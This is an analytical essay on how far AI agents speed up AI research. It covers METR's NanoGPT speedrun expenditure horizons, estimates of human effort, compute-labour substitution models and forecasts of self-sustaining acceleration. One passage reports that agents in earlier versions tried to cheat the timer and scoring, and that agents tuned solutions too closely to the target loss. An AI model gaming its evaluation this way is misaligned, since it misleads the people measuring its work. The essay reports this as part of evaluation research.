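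An agent's training data may also include the human solutions, because the contest's code is public. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Starting an agent from the latest record prevents it from copying later entries, because none exist yet, but it can still draw on research papers. METR considers this indirect knowledge harder to rule out. Human experts read papers too, so some use of them is fair, but advance knowledge of which changes went on to set records is a much bigger advantage.

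METR notes that this makes it hard to choose a starting record, because the model may have seen the records that followed an older one, and a recent one may already include other agents' work. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train models on NanoGPT. If they do, an agent's gains on this contest would overstate what it could do on an unfamiliar problem.

Entries made after the agents finish can sometimes show whether people could have matched their result. The agents reached 2,930 steps in May, and by August someone had claimed 2,600. If people made that entry on their own, the community needed no more than about three months to match the agents, although we don't know how much compute the entry used. The record fell from 2,990 to 2,600 at an average of about 30 steps a week, so the agents' 60-step lead equals about two weeks of public progress.

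However, Prime Intellect had published the May agents' notes, scripts and settings, so any later contestant could have started from them. To find out whether people would have reached 2,600 without that help, someone would have to trace where each part of the entry came from, as METR did for the time track.

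## How is human effort estimated when nobody measured it?

Tracing where a contest's ideas came from doesn't show how long people worked to find them. METR (2026) suggested in April that the speedrun's long public history could still give a rough curve of the human effort that progress took. In July, METR estimated that curve for the time track and compared it with runs by six AI models.

To find a model's expenditure horizon, METR runs the model as an agent and plots its best result against the money spent so far on inference and experiments. It then estimates a second curve, showing what people would have achieved with the same amounts of money. The horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross.

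### Why a second run adds less than the first

The curves cross only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why they would by comparing the possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all the apples, but the agent is a short robot that can reach only the low ones. A laboratory whose agent outperforms a person on $1,000 therefore can't expect ten times the gain from running it ten times.

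If a share λ of the apples is within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H),

where x_H and x_A are the sums spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of spending.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds 90% of those in one run. A person finds 10% of the remaining apples each month, and a run costs as much as one month of the person's pay. These invented figures give the following shares of apples found.

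| Spending, in months of pay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 27% | 29.7% | just under 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Person only | 10% | 19% | 27% | 30% | 47% |

One run finds as much as the person does in three months. A second run adds 2.7 percentage points, which would take the person about a week and a half. More runs never bring the total above 30%, which the person reaches in 3.4 months and can then exceed. The expenditure horizon in this example is therefore 3.4 months' pay.

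The laboratory saves less than that. METR's "cost saving" measure assumes that the laboratory stops the agent once the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a person. Here that happens just before the end of the first run, when the agent has done 2.9 months' worth of work for slightly less than one month's pay, so the laboratory saves about two months' pay. METR thinks this measure reflects the agent's economic value somewhat better, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to estimate.

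In this model, earlier human work doesn't affect the horizon, because people pick high and low apples at the same rate and the agent's first run still removes 27% of whatever is left. Earlier agent work can eliminate the horizon, because after one full agent run, the person finds more per dollar than the agent from the start. This is why METR prefers a starting point that earlier agents haven't worked on.

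Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model leaves out parts of how research works, including human discoveries that open up new improvements for agents. Muon, which people invented and agents later refined, is probably an example. After a breakthrough like that, a second agent run could be worth as much as the first. Newer AI models can also find improvements that were out of reach for earlier ones.

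The model doesn't suit work made up of many separate jobs. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about ten hours per fix. Because the fixes were separate, their hours can be added together, and eight people could in principle have done the work in six months.

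### Two interviews and an AI judge

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the contest's 82 records. It asked how long they had spent on six of those records, which it chose to represent different kinds of improvement.

| Record | Reduction in training time | Hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
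| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The human effort needed for a 1% gain varied about fourteenfold between records. An average over many records could still be useful, but it is a very rough guide to the effort needed for a single improvement of 1% or 2%.

METR then had an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record. METR gave the judge the code changes, the discussion around them and the timing logs, and told it to estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to get there from the previous record, including time for research, coding and experiments. METR also warned it that a solution looks easier to find once it is finished, and that five changed lines might have taken weeks.

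The judge's average was 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, its total was about 90 hours, compared with the contributors' 142. METR therefore multiplied all the judge's estimates by 142/90, or about 1.58, which gives roughly 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

The correction factor has a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, so a 1% gain could take about 11 to 26 hours and cost $1,600 to $3,900. This range reflects only the uncertainty from having few records. It doesn't allow for the possibility that both contributors misremembered their hours in the same direction, or that they work faster than other people.

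Applying one factor to every record can correct the total, but it doesn't identify which records were hard. The contributor behind record 46 reported spending 40 hours on reading and experiments before making a fairly small code change, while the judge estimated about seven hours. METR also compared the judge's estimates for whole records with its estimates for their individual steps. The correlation was 0.88, which shows that the judge is consistent. But both sets of estimates were based on finished code, so they could miss the same work.

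METR's instructions to the judge also influenced one of METR's findings. The judge's estimates imply that an invented idea takes about eight times as many hours per 1% improvement as an idea imported from elsewhere. But METR had told the judge how novel each record was and that inventions need more exploration, so the judge was likely to give inventions more hours whatever the code looked like.

The corrected estimates add up to about 1,650 hours for the whole contest, or $250,000. The first $50,000 covers the early, mostly borrowed improvements, at about $200 for each 1% cut in training time. From record 19 onwards, people cut the training time by a further 57%, which equals about 84 successive cuts of 1%. Dividing the remaining $200,000 by 84 gives about $2,400 per cut, close to METR's figure of $2,500.

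METR expected each further 1% cut in training time to take more effort, and was surprised that the effort hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The judge might have missed a rise in difficulty, but both contributors also said that finding improvements took them about as long as before, because their tools and intuition got better while the remaining ideas got harder to find. A new team would have to look for those harder ideas without that experience.

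### Work that leaves no trace in the code

Both contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. The interview figures include time spent on the failures that led up to a record. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days before one of them became record 58, and the 28 hours counted for that record include those three days. The figures leave out projects that never produced a record and everyone who tried the contest and gave up. METR is somewhat reassured that ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the progress, but all 38 succeeded at least once, so this doesn't show how much work other people put into failed attempts.

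Background thinking is a larger omission from METR's estimate. In the main text, METR says one contributor spent "several days" over a year thinking about ideas and chatting with others, but in the appendix it gives the figure as about 500 hours, more than twelve working weeks. That is nearly a third of the estimate for the entire contest.

This contributor had 18 records, so the 500 hours come to about 28 hours per record. If each of the six records in the table also took that much thinking, their total would rise from 142 hours to 309. A 1% improvement would then take about 32 hours and cost $4,700.

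Three of the six records also drew on published research, and METR didn't count the hours that went into that research. Leaving them out seems right for estimating human-equivalent effort, because the papers were part of the starting point and the agents had probably learned from the same literature in training. Those hours would matter to someone asking how much work the progress took across society as a whole.

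Time spent learning the problem is harder to classify. One contributor's first record took about 70 hours, mostly to learn the code and the submission process. The figure of 16 hours per 1% therefore applies to people who already know the speedrun well. A newcomer could spend several times as long on a first small improvement. Contributors may also have used AI to write code, in which case people without AI would need even longer.

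Nearly all these omissions make people look cheaper than they were, so METR's method probably undervalues what the agents did.

### What the agents found for $10,000

Each agent started from record 78, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds, and had up to $10,000 and five days. It had four machines, each with eight H100s, and could score its attempts as often as it liked. If an agent tried to stop early, METR's software prompted it to keep going. METR kept the timer and the scoring code out of the agents' reach, after agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions.

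METR re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. After these checks, Opus 4.8's solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting record and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. The gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only noise. The other models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made. He judged about 70% of them worth adding to the public code, although those changes accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which the model found by timing each training step. He also liked Opus 4.8's decision to give the final stage of training a larger share of the steps, which cut about 60 steps.

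The maintainer rejected changes that depended too closely on the exact target loss. Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target, while GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. He described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of which just rearranged a few settings.

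The human-effort curve includes only improvements that the maintainer accepted, so it is fairer to count only the accepted part of the agents' gains. The accepted gains are about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, equivalent to roughly 14 and 8 hours of human work.

METR's headline horizons include the rejected changes and depend heavily on how much human effort a 1% improvement is assumed to take. The last column below shows how much Opus 4.8 had improved on the record at each crossing, calculated by dividing its horizon by that effort.

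| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.12% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.32% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.44% |

Between the first two rows, the human cost rises 2.5-fold, but Opus 4.8's horizon rises more than 27-fold. Early in the run, the agent gained about 1% per $1,000, so a human line with the same slope crosses the agent's curve almost immediately. If human progress costs slightly more, the line stays below the curve for thousands of dollars. Between the second and third rows, the agent's curve is nearly flat, and the horizon rises roughly in proportion to the human cost. The $14,400 figure is beyond METR's $10,000 budget, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress.

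METR argues that an error in the human cost distorts the horizon more than the estimated gain from using agents, and that the ranking of models should mostly stay the same. In the table, the gain does change less than the horizon, but it still falls elevenfold between the middle row and the top one. The ranking also reverses in the top row, though the difference is only $40.

The human cost is more useful than the horizon for estimating how long people would have needed. At $150 an hour, the three costs in the table imply that Opus 4.8's final 1.5% would have taken one person about 10, 25 or 100 hours. By the middle estimate, an experienced contributor could have done for $3,750 what the agent spent $10,000 to achieve.

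Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the strongest models. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 used experiment compute almost three times as efficiently as Opus 4.8, so current models would probably have longer horizons on the speedrun. METR also started from a record that already included some AI-generated improvements, which should shorten the horizons if the apple-picking model is right.

### Equal money and unequal compute

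The agents' costs include their experiments, but METR's human curve covers only labour. METR left out compute for the human work because people used so little of it. Each of the two contributors spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and one worked mostly on a single GPU to save money.

Over 25 records, that spending is $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour. Including it would raise the human cost of a 1% gain from $2,500 to about $2,700, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

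The gap in compute matters much more for the equal-compute question. The two contributors spent roughly $150 to $200 on GPUs for each 1%. If experiments made up their usual 70 to 90% of the cost, Opus 4.8 spent $7,000 to $9,000 on them for its 1.5%, or about 30 times as much per 1%. The comparison is rough because the contributors were working from memory and one of them also used a free GPU. METR doubts that a thriftier set-up would have changed the largest improvement the agents found.

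An expenditure horizon therefore compares people and agents that spend the same amount of money but use very different amounts of compute. With equal compute, people would have had far more hardware than they were used to, which could only shorten the human-equivalent time. The extra hardware would probably help a little, because contributors who run experiments one at a time on a single GPU would spend less time waiting.

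Despite the poor data, it is fairly clear that people could have matched this result with more time. One experienced contributor with the agents' compute would probably have matched Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement within a week or two, and even the longest estimate in the table is two and a half working weeks. Contestants had also gone much further before Recursive's AI system set its record, cutting the time by nearly 7%, from 85.56 to 79.7 seconds, though some of them may have used AI too.

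### Extrapolating past the last human result

METR extends the human curve only 1.5% beyond record 78, after the effort needed for progress had stayed steady while training speed doubled. Other estimates rest on less evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an outside test in which the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four. They had human results only for a simplified version of the task, so the estimate depends on how much harder they thought the full version was.

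Anthropic's training-code task requires a much longer extrapolation. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. That figure is also an estimate, because according to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, 4x is the score of an expert's reference solution, which Anthropic considers equivalent to four to eight hours of work.

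The training code runs on CPUs alone, so compute would hardly limit a person on this task. We don't know how many hours a person would need to get from 4x to 52x, or whether they could get there at all.

The simplest assumption is that every proportional gain takes equally long. Reaching 52x then takes ln(52)/ln(4), or 2.85, times as long as reaching 4x, which gives 11 to 23 hours. METR mentions a standard model of research in which progress gets harder as technology improves, at a rate set by a parameter β. In that model, reaching 52x takes (52^β − 1)/(4^β − 1) times as long as reaching 4x. The speedrun data suggest that β is near zero over one doubling of speed, which matches the simplest assumption. Nobody has measured β for Anthropic's task, so the table is only an illustration.

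| Assumption about a person's progress | Time to reach 52x |
|---|---|
| Each proportional gain takes equally long (β = 0) | 11 to 23 hours |
| Each additional 1x takes equally long (β = 1) | 68 to 136 hours |
| Progress gets harder faster still (β = 2) | 720 to 1,440 hours |
| Each 4-to-8-hour block brings half the proportional gain of the one before, measured in logarithms | Never, because progress levels off at 16x |

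The answers range from a day and a half of work to never. As with TasteVal's experts, the answer depends on how quickly the human curve flattens, and here the curve has only one estimated point. Anthropic warns against relying on the 52x figure itself, because a speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It considers comparisons between models, or with a person on the same task, more informative.

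Anthropic's estimates for a related task suggest that it is too optimistic to assume equal proportional gains take equal time. In the kernel task, models speed up a small, heavily used piece of low-level code. Anthropic equates a 4x speed-up with one hour of human work, 200x with eight hours and 300x with forty. If each further 4x gain also took an hour, a person would reach 300x in just over four hours, about a tenth of Anthropic's figure. By these estimates, the 1.5-fold gain from 200x to 300x alone takes 32 hours.

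Mythos Preview's best result on the kernel task was 399x. At the pace Anthropic assumes between 200x and 300x, people would need about 63 hours to match it, and longer if their progress kept slowing. If the training-code task gets harder in a similar way, 23 hours is much too low an estimate for 52x. The expert who wrote the 4x solution could test this by spending another forty hours on that solution.

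## Would a whole laboratory, given longer, get as far on the same compute?

Compute would hardly limit a person working on Anthropic's training-code task, but it does limit a company that develops frontier models. The company's yearly progress comes from thousands of experiments that compete for the same GPUs, and its staff wouldn't get more GPUs by having more time to think. If automation doubled the company's progress in a year, could its human staff have made the same progress by spreading the same compute over several years?

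### Three imagined companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three companies with the same total compute (10 million H100-years) but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a frontier company today | A normal mix | All as good as the world's best |

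AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The argument has four steps.

1. SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output.
2. The companies have the same total compute, so the difference must come from labour.
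3. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp changes labour by at least as much in the other direction.
4. There is no particular reason why extra labour should stop helping at exactly the level companies have now. AutomatedCorp should therefore make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp, and their best guess is twenty times.

Anyone who expects full automation to speed up progress only slightly has to reject one of these steps. They could say that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, which few people find plausible, or explain why losing labour hurts much more than gaining it helps.

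One objection is that SlowCorp is too strange for our intuitions about it to be useful. To use its compute in a week, it needs 500 million GPUs, or 625,000 per employee, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. Nobody has worked out how to do research that way, and some training runs take longer than a week on any number of GPUs. SlowCorp might fail for these reasons, which don't apply to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any trouble SlowCorp has in splitting its work across GPUs. They also suggest giving its staff two weeks if one seems too short to get anything started. These allowances make the comparison fairer, but we still have to imagine a company that has fully adapted to conditions no company has faced.

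A second objection is that today's mix of labour and compute may be special because companies choose it. A company that spends its money well will hire people and buy GPUs until an extra dollar is equally useful spent on either, so a large move away from that mix could do a lot of harm in one direction and little good in the other. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of growing wheat, where a hundred times less water would destroy most of the crop but a hundred times more would hardly increase it.

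They doubt that this matters much for AI. The compute used in machine-learning research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, so research has worked with many different mixes of compute and human effort. Companies also can't pay to make their staff think much faster, so they have never balanced speed of thought against compute. The first point seems weaker to me than the second, because frontier models have grown along with compute, and the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a company can run may have changed very little since 2012.

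Researchers may also already choose experiments so well that faster thinking would add little. In reply, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and have the same compute. The aliens could just as easily argue that they were near the limit of what faster thinking can add, and they would be wrong, because becoming like us would help them a lot. This is a good reason not to assume that the limit is just above our own level, but we can't infer from it how far above us the limit is. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a limit may exist.

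### Compute and labour in one formula

Economists can state the disagreement more exactly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine experiment compute K and labour L into research effort F:

F(K, L) = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ reflects how much compute contributes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more labour, for example by designing its experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas case. At σ = 0, the inputs are strict complements, so extra labour is useless without extra compute.

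Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and compute, then gets ten times the labour-hours on the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If companies spend efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input, so I set γ, compute's share, to 2/3. In the Cobb-Douglas case, research effort rises by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2.

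| Substitution | σ | Effort with ten times the labour | Labour needed to double effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.58 | 3.2 times | 4.7 times |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 2.2 times | 8 times |
| Difficult | 0.5 | 1.4 times | Impossible, as the limit is 1.5 times |
| Strict complements | 0 | No change | Impossible |

The same formula can test the argument about the three companies. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for extra staff helping less in a larger company by making the change in staff fivefold from NormalCorp down to SlowCorp and fiftyfold from NormalCorp up to AutomatedCorp. This is roughly equivalent to using an exponent of 0.7 for the first change and 0.3 for the second. Since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2, the two changes have about the same effect. Multiplying each by the fiftyfold change in time gives SlowCorp about 154 times less effective labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp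 about 162 times more. These figures leave out differences in staff quality.

| σ | SlowCorp's effort, as a share of NormalCorp's | AutomatedCorp's effort, as a multiple of NormalCorp's |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 54% | 31 |
| 1 | 19% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 0 | Under 1% | 1 |

The worse SlowCorp does in this table, the less automation helps. If SlowCorp achieves a tenth of what NormalCorp does, σ is about 0.83 and AutomatedCorp achieves only 3.3 times as much as NormalCorp, well short of ten. A strong intuition that SlowCorp would achieve very little could therefore count against a large speed-up from automation.

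Greenblatt and Lifland could reply that the table assumes the balanced starting point they reject. If companies are already short of fast, excellent researchers whom they can't hire at any price, salaries understate what such labour is worth. In the Cobb-Douglas case, their guess of a twentyfold gain would require a labour weight of about 0.6 instead of a third. The dispute is therefore partly about σ and partly about whether companies already have such a shortage.

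### The same compute over more years

A human laboratory that takes longer over a project gets more labour-hours but no more compute. Suppose it spreads one year's compute over n years without changing its staff. Each year it has K/n of compute and L of labour, so its total effort is n × F(K/n, L). In this formula, multiplying both inputs by n multiplies effort by n, so the total equals F(K, nL), the effort the laboratory would get from n times the labour in one year.

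The last column of the first table therefore also gives a human-equivalent time. If an automated laboratory gets twice as much research effort from a year's compute as people would have, the same people would need 4.7 years to match it when substitution is easy and eight years in the Cobb-Douglas case. They would never match it if σ were 0.5 or less. This calculation assumes that ideas stay equally hard to find and that the laboratory's methods don't go out of date.

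It also leaves out duplicated work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, accounts for this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. Like Whitfill and Wu, it makes the rate of progress proportional to effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort in a given year increases progress by only 62%, because some people pursue the same idea or run experiments that someone else's results would have made unnecessary.

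Working for longer avoids much of this penalty, unlike hiring more people. Over n years, the original staff make progress of n^(1−λ) × F(K, nL)^λ, compared with F(K, nL)^λ for a company that hires n times the staff for one year. The next table shows progress as a multiple of what the original staff achieve in one year, with λ = 0.7 and one year's compute in every cell.

| σ | Ten times the staff for one year | The same staff for ten years |
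|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Even with strict complements, the same people make twice as much progress over ten years as over one. They run the same number of experiments but fewer at a time, so the whole company benefits from extra rounds of experiments. If parallel work carries a penalty, then a "no" to the reach question is much less secure than the first table suggests.

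The formula doesn't make sense for very long projects. It implies that a century on a handful of GPUs would get a laboratory even further, but a company can't test a frontier-scale idea without running a lot of GPUs at once. λ is also a guess. I took 0.7 from Greenblatt and Lifland, who apply it only to staff, and Whitfill and Wu leave measuring it to future work.

### What four companies' spending suggests

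Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how much compute and labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose to buy between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and the company then gives each employee six times as much compute, σ is about 2.6.

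They estimated two versions of the model with the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The first version uses the total compute available for research. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. An experiment on a model the size of GPT-4 needs far more compute than one on a model the size of GPT-2, so a company's compute can grow every year without letting it run more of these experiments.

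The first version gives σ = 2.58, which means compute can easily substitute for labour. The second gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements. Both versions use the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they should if it can replace labour. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share on those too, as they would if people were of little use without them.

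Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each version. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the regression completely changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if the first version is right.

The estimates are also less stable than they look. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results throughout, but when they calculate compute prices differently, the first version gives σ = 0.89, slightly below 1, which would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. With data only from 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out either possibility.

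The main problem is that they had no yearly data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments, the central quantity in the second version, therefore never changes in their data. This could bias both estimates if the true ratio changed over time, but would do no harm if it stayed constant. The 2024 figure is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research.

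Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. It would be hard to estimate σ from the survey, though. With a labour weight of a third, doubling the researchers raises effort by 20% if σ is 0.5, 26% if it is 1 and 30% if it is 2.58. Few managers could tell these increases apart, even though the three values of σ imply very different results for a hundredfold increase in labour.

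The answer also affects whether AI progress could become explosive without more hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, even unlimited AI researchers can't cause explosive growth unless each advance makes the next one much easier to find. In that case people could have caused explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, explosive growth is possible. But their model treats all labour as equally good, so it doesn't test Greenblatt and Lifland's point about faster and better researchers.

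### Five researchers' guesses

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy would have that employee's skills and think 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in labour. The company would have enough extra compute to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

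| Researcher | Normal progress, and the time it would take with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times faster. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if a 900-fold increase in labour speeds up progress 2 to 20 times, the implied labour weight is between 0.10 and 0.44. The weight of one third I used above is well within that range.

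The researchers disagreed most about how much compute a company could save by using it better. Estimates of the gain from better experiment design ran from 10% to fivefold. One researcher thought competent people already designed experiments nearly as well as possible. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could matter a lot. On TasteVal's small tasks, Opus 5.5 needed well under half the experts' compute for the same score, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates. But several of the researchers' doubts were about scale. Some methods fail on small models and work on large ones, so a laboratory can't always replace a large experiment with several small ones.

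In the interviews, the human company gets more total compute because it works for longer. The fifth researcher estimates that the automated company would make three years' progress in one year, using one year's compute, while a human company would have three years' compute, with much more in the later years. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips in general, the human company would use about 15 times as much over the three years (1 + 3.3 + 10.9). If it had only the automated company's compute, it would need more than three years to make the same progress, and perhaps never could. The speed-ups in the table therefore understate the human-equivalent time on equal compute.

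They are also rough guesses from five people the interviewers knew professionally. The interviews took place in March 2024, before the researchers could have used the coding agents that laboratories now rely on.

### Has AI doubled a laboratory's progress?

To say that AI has doubled a company's rate of progress, we need to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without it. No leading company keeps a human-only laboratory for comparison, so we have to make the estimate indirectly, either from how much AI helps individual employees or by comparing total progress with an earlier trend.

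Anthropic has published evidence of the first kind. Staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported achieving about four times as much with AI as without it, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who think this is very likely an overestimate. Even if it is right, four times the labour produces less than four times the progress on the same compute. With a labour weight of a third, research effort rises 1.8-fold if substitution is easy, 1.6-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case and 1.3-fold if σ is 0.5. In the Cobb-Douglas case, productivity would have to rise eightfold for research effort to double.

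Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This doesn't answer the question either, because AI may make code longer, and laboratories can write code much faster than they can test it. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with people's, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025, but nobody knows how to convert this percentage into a rate of progress.

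The trend method doesn't rely on what employees believe, but the earlier trend is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list two published estimates of how fast algorithms improved across the whole training process, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Because these gains compound, doubling a rate of 3.5-fold a year would mean 12-fold a year. The two estimates therefore differ by nearly as much as the doubling we would be trying to detect. A company would also have to subtract the effect of its own growth, since frontier laboratories have been increasing their staff two- to threefold a year and have also expanded their compute quickly.

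Cunningham and colleagues use similar trend data to set the 15% threshold above which AI progress would keep accelerating on its own. In their calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, to lead to at least one more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

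They get their estimate of 9% per point by spreading the fourfold uplift over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, since 4^(1/16) is 1.09. This assumes AI gave no uplift at the start of that period. It also treats the uplift in people's work as an equal increase in total research effort, which they acknowledge is too generous. If effort rose only 1.6-fold, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, each point added about 3%. But both figures are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

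### From TasteVal to a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that choosing experiments better could make up for a shortage of compute. If a model picks experiments twice as well, it learns as much from one GPU-hour as it otherwise would from two. They put TasteVal's results into two forecasting models to see how much this could matter.

The AI Futures Model simulates how quickly AI would improve after it has taken over all coding. One possible outcome is a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, chose parameters under which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch index. With those parameters, 51% of simulations have this outcome. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Using that rate in the model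 raises the share of simulations with this outcome to 88%, and the chance of AI that far surpasses people before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

This result assumes that the recent rate will continue and will hold for much larger experiments than TasteVal's, including those that laboratories run in parallel. It also assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, will improve equally fast. The rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so TasteVal's data are compatible with Kokotajlo's original figure, which would leave the forecast unchanged. Before December 2025 the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, and the acceleration since then may partly reflect models reaching the flat part of the returns curve.

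For the second forecast, Jaffe and Sherburn add taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Taste doubles the value of experiment compute every 4.6 points, a growth rate of about 0.151 per point (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.6). More capable models also do more with each unit of inference compute, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate this gain at 0.15 to 0.3 per point. Each effect counts in proportion to its share of research spending, and acceleration sustains itself if the weighted total exceeds 0.154.

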